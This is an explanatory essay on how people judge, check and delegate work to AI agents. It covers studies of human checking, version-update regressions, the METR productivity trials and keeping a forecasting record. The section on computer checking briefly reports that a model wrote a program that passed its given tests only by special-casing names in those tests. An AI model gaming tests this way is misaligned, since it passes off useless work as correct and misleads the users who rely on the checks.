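The researchers designed the other task to fall outside the frontier. Consultants used a spreadsheet and interview notes to recommend a strategy for a company's brands. GPT-4 handled the numbers but missed a clue in the notes. Of the consultants working without AI, 84.5% got the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those given GPT-4 and 60% of those given both GPT-4 and the overview.

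About two-thirds of the consultants with AI still reached the right answer, so they weren't just copying its output. But the others had no sign in the output that this task was different. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that AI made the recommendations seem better, although they were correct less often. A manager who judged them by how well they read would have wrongly concluded that AI was suited to this task.

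These figures come from GPT-4, which is long out of date, and a current model might well find the clue. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that AI has passed human expert baselines on many well-specified tasks but remains weaker than people at long tasks and at judging its own certainty. The brand task still shows how experienced people behave when an AI system is wrong, but not how often that happens, because the researchers chose a task on which the system would fail.

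In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), misleading AI advice lowered nonexperts' performance on an art task from 51.2% to 34.0%, and professionals' performance on a dermatology task from 51.0% to 43.9%. In the art task, people who held up better against misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct, apparently because some of them were resisting advice in general.

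### Checking the plan first

Many agents write a plan before they start, and reading it seems an easy way to catch mistakes early. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent that ran on GPT-3.5, a very old model. The agent planned and carried out six everyday jobs in a simulation, such as exchanging currency, booking flights and setting an alarm. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, approve or override each action, do both, or do neither.

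Three of the six plans contained flaws. Among people who couldn't edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted the flawed ones, depending on the task and group, and 81% to 97% trusted the good ones. The flawed plans were tidy and covered most of what the task required, which seems to have been enough for people to trust them.

Letting people edit the agent's plans didn't bring their trust closer to the plans' real quality, and it had mixed effects on the results. In the currency exchange task, where the plan had combined two transactions into one step, editing raised the success rate from 0% to 10%. In the alarm task, where the plan was already correct, editing lowered it from 95% to 75%. Stepping in while the agent worked was more useful in the trip-planning task, where the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who could override it succeeded 23% of the time, compared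 with 6% for those who couldn't. Taking part in both planning and execution was more tiring.

The decision rule assumes that a check never spoils a correct result. If checking instead turns 5% of correct results into unnoticed errors, then at 80% reliability this happens in 4% of tasks. Each such error reduces the user's payoff by 1,000, because she loses the 100 she would have gained and suffers 900 in damage. Her average gain from checking therefore falls by 40, from 14 to −26. The official should open the ordinance before she changes a row that merely looks odd.

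### What experts catch

Expertise should raise the detection rate, but perhaps by less than people expect. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), 20 data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers at a large technology company each had 30 minutes to work with the same agent on a model that predicts which employees will leave a company.

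The data didn't record who had left, as the instructions pointed out, so participants had to construct a substitute. An agent given the whole job at once would build the substitute from certain columns of the data and then use the same columns to predict it. The model would then appear to be over 90% accurate, but only because its inputs were the columns used to define who had left.

Fifteen participants produced a model, and eleven of the models contained this error. None of those eleven participants noticed it, including four who counted as experts based on their self-reported experience and confidence. Only two participants, both data scientists, noticed the problem or deliberately avoided it.

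In two further exercises without AI, the same people looked for flaws in a plan and in a finished analysis. More than half caught most of the mistakes that were visible in the text, but hardly anyone caught those that required comparing a claim with the evidence. For example, the analysis reported correlations very close to zero and then explained what a negative correlation would mean, and none of the 20 people objected. A reviewer's detection rate can evidently be 70% for one kind of error and zero for another. The official may be good at noticing a fee that looks too high, but this won't help her notice that a city has repealed the rule.

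Trust was a poor guide too, since people who were more comfortable delegating to AI were more confident in their finished work (a correlation of 0.68) but didn't produce better work. Careful checking also took time that participants didn't have. The seven who understood their own analysis best completed an average of 30% of the job, compared with 76% for the others.

Ma and colleagues call their findings hypotheses for larger studies to test. Their sample was small and came from one company, and they had verified beforehand that the agent would fall into the trap. The original job allowed several days, and with more time the experts might have caught far more.

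### How software engineers choose

Software engineers have more practice at these decisions than most people. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Respondents reported using Claude in 59% of their work on average, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work.

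They mostly handed over tasks that were easy to check, low-stakes, self-contained or boring. They kept for themselves design decisions and anything that depended on knowing the organisation. Few of these criteria concern the model's ability. An easily checked task has a low k and a high d, throwaway code has a low c, and escaping a dull job adds to v.

The engineers disagreed about whether to delegate work inside or outside their own expertise. Claude saves them more time on unfamiliar work, but they are worse at spotting its errors there. A security engineer described one solution Claude proposed as "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented junior engineer would suggest. Only an experienced person would have seen the danger. Some engineers handled this tradeoff by delegating unfamiliar work only when it was also simple.

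Anthropic sells the product in question, and its staff know it unusually well. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent survey of 203 developers, conducted in August and September 2026, that found similar reasons for not delegating work. In the survey, 59% worked without an agent when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, 51% when they wanted to understand a problem or practise a skill, and 38% when correcting the agent would take more effort than doing the work.

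Bowman, in *Against Vibes*, reaches much the same list by argument. He says a model's usefulness depends on the effort of describing the task, the effort of verifying the result, and whether the process matters as well as the product. The first is easy to add to the decision rule. If writing the instructions costs 20, the threshold below which it is better to do the task yourself rises from 75% to 82%. The third explains why a student should write a program that an agent could write perfectly, since a correct result from the agent has almost no value in that case.

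The survey also gives reason to doubt that developers fit their supervision to the task. Developers rated how much autonomy they gave agents in eleven activities, such as testing, documentation and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in these ratings, and differences between activities only 2.1%. Some of the differences between developers may be sensible, since some have more at stake or are better able to check the agent's work. The remaining 70% could also include developers adjusting to each activity in their own ways. But if agents are much better at some of these activities than at others, one would expect the activity to matter more.

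People can also check one part of an agent's work carefully and approve another without looking closely. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action, such as running a command or reading a sensitive file, without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers. An action can do damage that never appears in the code, so reading the code afterwards cannot detect it. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70%, compared with 43%), even after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much they used agents.

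In more than half of the survey responses about what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, developers called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. In the decision rule, limiting what an agent can do and being able to undo its actions both reduce the loss from an error. If they reduce that loss from 900 to 100, the reliability needed for unchecked use drops from 90% to 50% without any improvement in the agent.

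All these figures are self-reported, and developers can be wrong even about something as basic as their own speed. Wu and colleagues cite a trial in which experienced open-source developers believed that AI had made them faster, although they had taken 19% longer. The trial tested AI tools from early 2025, so the slowdown may have disappeared since, but the developers' misjudgment is a reason to time a few tasks before concluding that delegating saves time.

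### When a computer does the checking

Mathematicians can check a proof with a program such as Lean, which rejects every invalid step. The detection rate, d, is then effectively 100% for that kind of error, and the effort of a check, k, is small. If p is the chance that the proof is correct and v is the value of a correct proof, the average gain from delegating and checking is p × v − k, which is positive whenever p is above k / v. For example, if v is 100 and k is 1, delegating is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 1%.

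When a check reliably catches errors, users no longer have to weigh the harm of an undetected one, so the agent's skill and honesty don't matter much. The model behind OpenAI's October results fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. Accepting its proofs unchecked would be reckless, but with a quick and reliable check, the 94% of attempts that fail waste only a little computing time. A mathematician can also have the agent retry a problem until a proof passes.

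As with the Riemann hypothesis, a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, because Lean cannot detect a mismatch.

Ordinary software tests resemble formal verification but are much weaker. Bowman spent eight hours prompting Claude Opus 4.6 to write a program that translates his own grammar notation into another language. The program passed the tests he had given the model, but it contained special cases for names in those tests, and he judged it useless. He still thinks models should be useful where verification is highly reliable and automatic, but adds that formal methods aren't necessarily cheap.

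He also predicts that better models may be harder to verify, because the errors that remain will be subtler. Suppose an agent improves from 80% to 90% reliability, but the user's detection rate drops from 80% to 40% because the obvious errors are gone. With v = 100, c = 900 and k = 30, the average gain from delegating and then checking falls from 14 to 6, so the user is slightly worse off even though the agent is wrong half as often. Bowman has no measurements to show that detection rates fall this fast. If they do, a user should switch to a different kind of check instead of repeating the old one.

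### Asking another model

Outside mathematics, the easiest check is often to have a second AI system review the output. It can read all of a long report in minutes, which a person can't, but how much it adds depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. In Wu and colleagues' survey, only 12% of developers relied on another AI tool to review an agent's code, while 56% inspected the changes themselves.

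Suppose each of two systems catches 80% of errors. If they miss errors independently, together they catch 96%. If instead neither can detect 15% of errors and each independently catches 94% of the rest, each still catches 80% overall, but together they catch only 85%. For an agent that is 80% reliable and whose errors each cause a loss of 900, adding the second system prevents an average loss of 29 per output in the first case and 9 in the second.

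The hidden error in Ma and colleagues' study was of the second kind for at least some participants. One participant had several agents criticise each other's work, and another asked the agent to compare its result with the list of requirements. Both ended up with complete analyses that contained the circular prediction. Comparing the result with the requirements was unlikely to uncover the problem, because a complete report can meet the requirements and still be wrong.

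Checking an agent's work with another company's model may help, but the check isn't fully independent. The participants' agent ran on an Anthropic model, and the researchers used an OpenAI model to suggest grades for the finished work. Two human experts then reviewed its 160 scores and corrected 15. Most of the corrections concerned the quality of the model in the finished work, where the AI grader sometimes missed the same circular prediction even though, unlike the participants, it had been told to look for that error.

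The official can make a second opinion more independent by choosing what the other system sees. If she gives it the finished report and asks for mistakes, it may accept the footnote that explains away the repeal notice. She can instead give it only the cities' names and ask which of their rental ordinances are still in force, so that it has to find the evidence again. If the two answers differ on an ordinance, at least one is wrong, and she knows to open that ordinance. Even if they agree, both systems may have relied on the same outdated page.

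### Dividing one afternoon

The official also has a fixed amount of time, so she may have to skip a worthwhile check to do a better one. Checking an item instead of simply accepting it prevents an average loss of (1 − p) × d × c. She can estimate this for each kind of item and compare it with the time the check takes. In the table, the reliabilities and detection rates are rough guesses, and an error that reaches the council takes her 200 minutes to correct and apologize for.

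| Item | Local reliability | Detection rate | Average loss prevented | Time for the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee copied from an ordinance | 98% | 95% | 4 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Whether the ordinance is still in force | 83% | 90% | 31 minutes | 5 minutes |
| District boundary on a zoning map | 60% | 90% | 72 minutes | 10 minutes |
| How strictly the city enforces its rules | 60% | 30% | 24 minutes | 60 minutes |

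She should start with the zoning maps, which save about seven minutes for every minute of checking, then check the repeals, which save about six. The fees aren't worth opening for their own sake, although she will see many of them anyway while looking for repeal notices.

The claims about enforcement are as unreliable as the maps, but an hour of searching would catch few of the errors. It still isn't safe to use them unchecked, because if a correct claim is worth 60 minutes to her, they would need to be 77% reliable (200 / 260), and they are only 60% reliable. She can leave the section out, or phone the two or three cities the council cares about most and ask how often they fine anyone.

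## Revising a mental model after experience and after a new release

Two months after the council meeting, the official needs the same table for fifty more cities. If a student had made the first one, the official would have shown him the repeal notices he missed and would expect him to look for them this time. She would also expect to be working with the same person, slightly more experienced and still able to copy a fee correctly. Supervisors take this for granted, so they can build a mental model of a student over years and revise it only a little at a time.

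With an agent, she can't count on any of it. A correction lasts only if she, or the agent's memory feature, writes it down. She could add an instruction to look for a repeal notice before filling in a row. That is worth doing, but the agent may apply the instruction only to repeals, while a student who had missed repeals would probably also start watching for ordinances that a court had suspended.

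The company may also have replaced the model in the meantime. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, counted four model releases from Google DeepMind in seven weeks in autumn 2026. Even Tao's change of view between 2024 and 2026 came from judging different systems, not one that had improved. New releases are usually better on average, so people may be tempted to keep their old mental model and only raise their estimate of the AI's overall ability a little.

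### Updates that move the errors

A more accurate release can make a user's mental model out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will end up back in hospital. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor has no reason to look for errors there, so she may make worse decisions with the new version.

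The researchers tested the idea with a game in which online workers sorted boxes with help from an AI named Marvin, which labelled each box as defective or not. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Workers could instead ask for a guaranteed correct answer, which earned nothing. They could not judge the boxes themselves, so they could do well only by learning where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

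Marvin was right 80% of the time for the first 75 boxes and 85% of the time for the next 75. For one group, the remaining errors all fell inside the old region, such as small blue squares. For another group, Marvin made errors in new places. The table shows the calculated average earnings per box in cents. The figures in the last column are based on the assumption that all the errors moved outside the old region.

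| What the worker does | Before the update | After it, with errors only in the old region | After it, with errors only in new places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every label | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Avoids the old error region | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Avoids the new error region | n/a | 3.4 | 3.4 |

A worker who never learned anything about Marvin gains from either update, but one who knew it well loses almost everything until she notices the change. In the experiment, workers whose Marvin made errors in new places did worse than workers whose Marvin never improved, although their results levelled off again as they learned the new pattern. They could learn it because the game showed after every box whether they had been right, whereas the official finds out only when she opens an ordinance.

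Bansal and colleagues also measured how often a better version keeps the old version's right answers. They trained simple prediction programs on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Every program improved, but the second versions kept only 40% to 76% of the first versions' right answers. Developers can raise this share by adding a penalty in training for errors that the old version didn't make, often with little loss of accuracy. But a high share doesn't fully protect the user. The doctor's new system would keep about 98% of the old right answers (93 of every 95), and the other 2% would all concern patients she had stopped worrying about.

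### The same problem in language models

A negative flip is an answer that was right before an update and wrong after it. *MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flips in updates to several families of language models, at rates above 60% for some combinations of model and task. Some of the high rates come from summarising, where even a small drop in a numerical score counted as a flip. Flips were more common when the new version was only slightly better overall, so it isn't safe to ignore a minor release.

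Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied real releases over about two years. In one of their test problems, a teacher gives five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, and fifteen students pay $15 each per class. Qwen2.5 correctly calculated the teacher's earnings as $7,425. Its successor, Qwen3, answered $2,925, the result of counting one weekday instead of five. On one set of programming problems, after each of five updates, the new version failed at least 8% of the problems that the old version had solved.

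It would help users to know in advance which answers an update will break. Sheng and Lu found that the old model's uncertainty about its answers only partly explains which ones break, and explains less on harder tasks. They also tried several measures of how far the new model had moved from the old one, but none worked best in every case. Most users couldn't calculate these measures because they require access to the model's internals.

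The study used small, open models that answered each question once, without a separate reasoning phase. Some flips may therefore be due to chance, on questions that both versions had about a 50% chance of answering correctly. The rates could be much lower for the leading models of late 2026.

Neither study tested users, and there seems to be no version of the Marvin experiment with a language-model agent. But *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which people often kept trusting an AI system after an update made it worse. If that holds for agents, the official will keep the old mental model after a new release, whether or not it is still accurate.

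### Whether early tasks shape later ones

In their study of students using OpenClaw, Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people's early interactions with an AI system disproportionately affect what they delegate to it later. They base this on an experiment in which Biswas and colleagues had people use one AI system for three kinds of task, but that experiment supports a weaker claim.

The system was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about images. Participants did ten rounds of each, in varying order, and saw the correct answer after every round. They carried their own impression of the system into the next task. Once the researchers accounted for that impression, the system's actual accuracy on the previous task did not help predict people's initial expectations for the next one. These beliefs strongly predicted whether people let the AI answer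 for them.

A good impression from one task leads to more delegation in the next. But only about a third of that impression carries over each time, so little of it should be left by the start of the third task. Biswas and colleagues didn't test whether the first task counts for more than later ones.

Other early impressions may last longer. *Rel-A.I* (2024) cites two studies in which people who started with an overconfident system still relied on it wrongly after its confidence became accurate. It's plausible that people forget a system's success rate sooner than they forget how they learned to interpret its confidence, but nobody has compared the two directly.

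### Experience without feedback

Participants in that three-task experiment all learned after each round whether the AI had been right, but in ordinary use people often don't. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference this feedback makes. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant and could change their answers. For some people, the assistant argued for the right answer in each of the first four conversations, and for others it always argued for the wrong one.

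When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the consistently right assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people had not learned which assistant to believe. Even with feedback, people relied heavily on the consistently right assistant from the start rather than coming to trust it over time. Reliance fell only when they saw an assistant make mistakes.

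The questions were hard to judge, since people in a pilot study got only 47% right with two options to choose from. Participants also had only five conversations to learn from. Someone who knows the subject would do better, and the official can recognise a repeal notice. But for the claims about enforcement, she is in much the same position as the participants without feedback. She could use the agent for a year and grow more comfortable with it without finding out whether those claims were true.

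### What developers believed about their own speed

Experienced people can misjudge an AI tool even when they see all the results. The best evidence is the trial mentioned earlier, in which software developers wrongly thought AI had sped them up. The evaluation organisation METR ran the trial between February and June 2025, and *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes it.

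The 16 developers worked on large, mature open-source projects that they had contributed to for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks that needed doing and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided randomly, with even odds, whether the developer could use AI on each task. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models at the time.

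| | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 119, but the developers thought afterward that it had taken 80. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they weren't bad at estimating time in general.

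Users could see how long a task had taken, but they did each task only once, so they couldn't compare the time it took with and without AI. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have remembered easier work as faster.

The slowdown found in the first trial is probably out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new ones took 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include no effect.

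METR thinks the true gain from AI is larger, because the developers who benefit most were the hardest to study. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to risk doing without AI, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged participation too.

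The follow-up changes the answer to whether AI speeds up experienced developers, but it doesn't show that developers have become better at estimating the speedup. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, which would mean taking 67% less time. The respondents were different people using newer tools, so the gap between 67% and the follow-up's 18% doesn't measure their error. But METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of a tenfold or greater gain in that value. METR could find public work by two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain.

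The follow-up data contain a more encouraging result. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) estimates a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. The developers seem to have had some idea of where AI helps, even if they were poor at predicting how much. Writing such predictions down makes it possible to check these two abilities separately.

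### Keeping a forecasting record

The official can do this with a spreadsheet. Before she opens an output, she writes down the kind of task and how likely she thinks the output is to be right. Then she checks the output and records whether it was right. She has to write her estimate first because a long, tidy report will raise it, and once she knows the result, she will tend to remember having expected it.

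After ten or more results, she can grade her forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the output was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. Suppose she checks ten rows and six are right.

| Her forecasts | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for every row | (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10 | 0.33 |
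| 60% for every row | (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 | 0.24 |
| 95% for five large cities (all right), 20% for five small towns (one right) | (5 × 0.05² + 1 × 0.8² + 4 × 0.2²) / 10 | 0.08 |

Forecasting 50% every time would score 0.25, so the 90% forecasts were worse than having no opinion. The 60% forecasts match the agent's average but don't help her choose which rows to check. The last set does help her choose, so she should record results by type of task. Three or four types are probably enough, since with twenty she would wait months for a second result in some of them.

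She can also write down a second probability after reading the output but before checking it. If these second estimates don't score better than the first ones, the cues she takes from the agent's wording and layout aren't helping her identify which outputs are right.

Ten results can correct a large mistake but can't give a precise figure. If a user believes an agent is right 90% of the time and then sees it get only six of ten tasks right, she can drop that belief, because an agent that accurate would score six or lower in only about one of every eighty sets of ten. The true rate could still be anywhere from about 26% to 88% (the 95% confidence interval).

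A clean record can also mislead. After 30 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 10%, because an agent that fails one time in ten has a 4% chance of completing 30 tasks without a mistake (0.9^30). As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible failure rate after a clean run is 3 divided by the number of trials. In the earlier example where an error cost 900, accepting work unchecked made sense above 96% reliability. She would need about 75 successes in a row to be reasonably sure, from a clean record alone, that the agent was that reliable.

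The record's accuracy also depends on her checks. If she looks up only the rows that seem odd, she will overestimate how often the agent fails, so she should pick some rows at random. If her checks miss a fifth of the errors, an agent that is right 80% of the time will appear to be right 84% of the time.

She also needs a comparison to find out whether the agent saves her time. She could list a few suitable tasks, estimate how long each would take, and flip a coin to decide which to do without the agent. With a dozen tasks, she would notice only a very large effect. METR's first trial used 246 tasks, and its result still ranged from 2% to 39% slower.

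### Rerunning real tasks on each release

When a new version arrives, the record describes a system she no longer uses. To find out how much of the record still holds, she can keep a small private set of real tasks with answers she has verified and give them to each new version. Twenty rows from the rental table would be enough to start. She should use the same instructions and saved notes each time, or she won't know whether a difference in the results comes from the model.

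If she fills such a set with the agent's worst failures, any new version will look good. Suppose the agent has an even chance of getting each of twenty rows right and happened to get them all wrong. If she ran the same version again, it would get about ten right, which would look like a great improvement even though nothing had changed. She also needs rows that the old version got right, preferably of the kinds she has stopped checking, because new errors do the most harm there.

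Rerunning twenty tasks after an update will reveal a big change but often miss a small one. If the update breaks 5% of the answers that used to be right, there is a 36% chance (0.95^20) that a set of twenty such answers will include none of the broken ones. With sixty answers, the chance falls to 5%. An agent can get the same task right on one run and wrong on the next, so it helps to run each task several times before concluding that the update broke it.

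The set also becomes less useful over time. Cities amend their ordinances, so the answers need updating. If she pastes the correct answers into a conversation or publishes them in a council report, a later model may have been trained on them. Once every version gets all twenty right, she can still use the set to detect a decline, but not to tell which version is better.

She then has to decide how much the old record should count. Biswas and colleagues use a standard formula that represents a belief as a number of imagined successes and failures and adds each new result to them. Suppose the old version was right about whether an ordinance was in force in 33 of 40 rows, and the new one is right in 10 out of 10. If she counts the old results in full, her estimate is 43 out of 50, or 86%. If she ignores them, it is 100%, based on only ten rows. If she counts the 40 old rows as only 10, because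 the new version is related to the old one but not the same, she gets 18.25 out of 20, or about 91%.

No formula tells her how much to discount the old record, but she can use the test set to judge roughly. If the new version succeeds and fails on the same rows as the old one, she can give the old record more weight. If several rows have changed in either direction, she should give it very little weight and go back to checking a few rows of every kind, including the fees.
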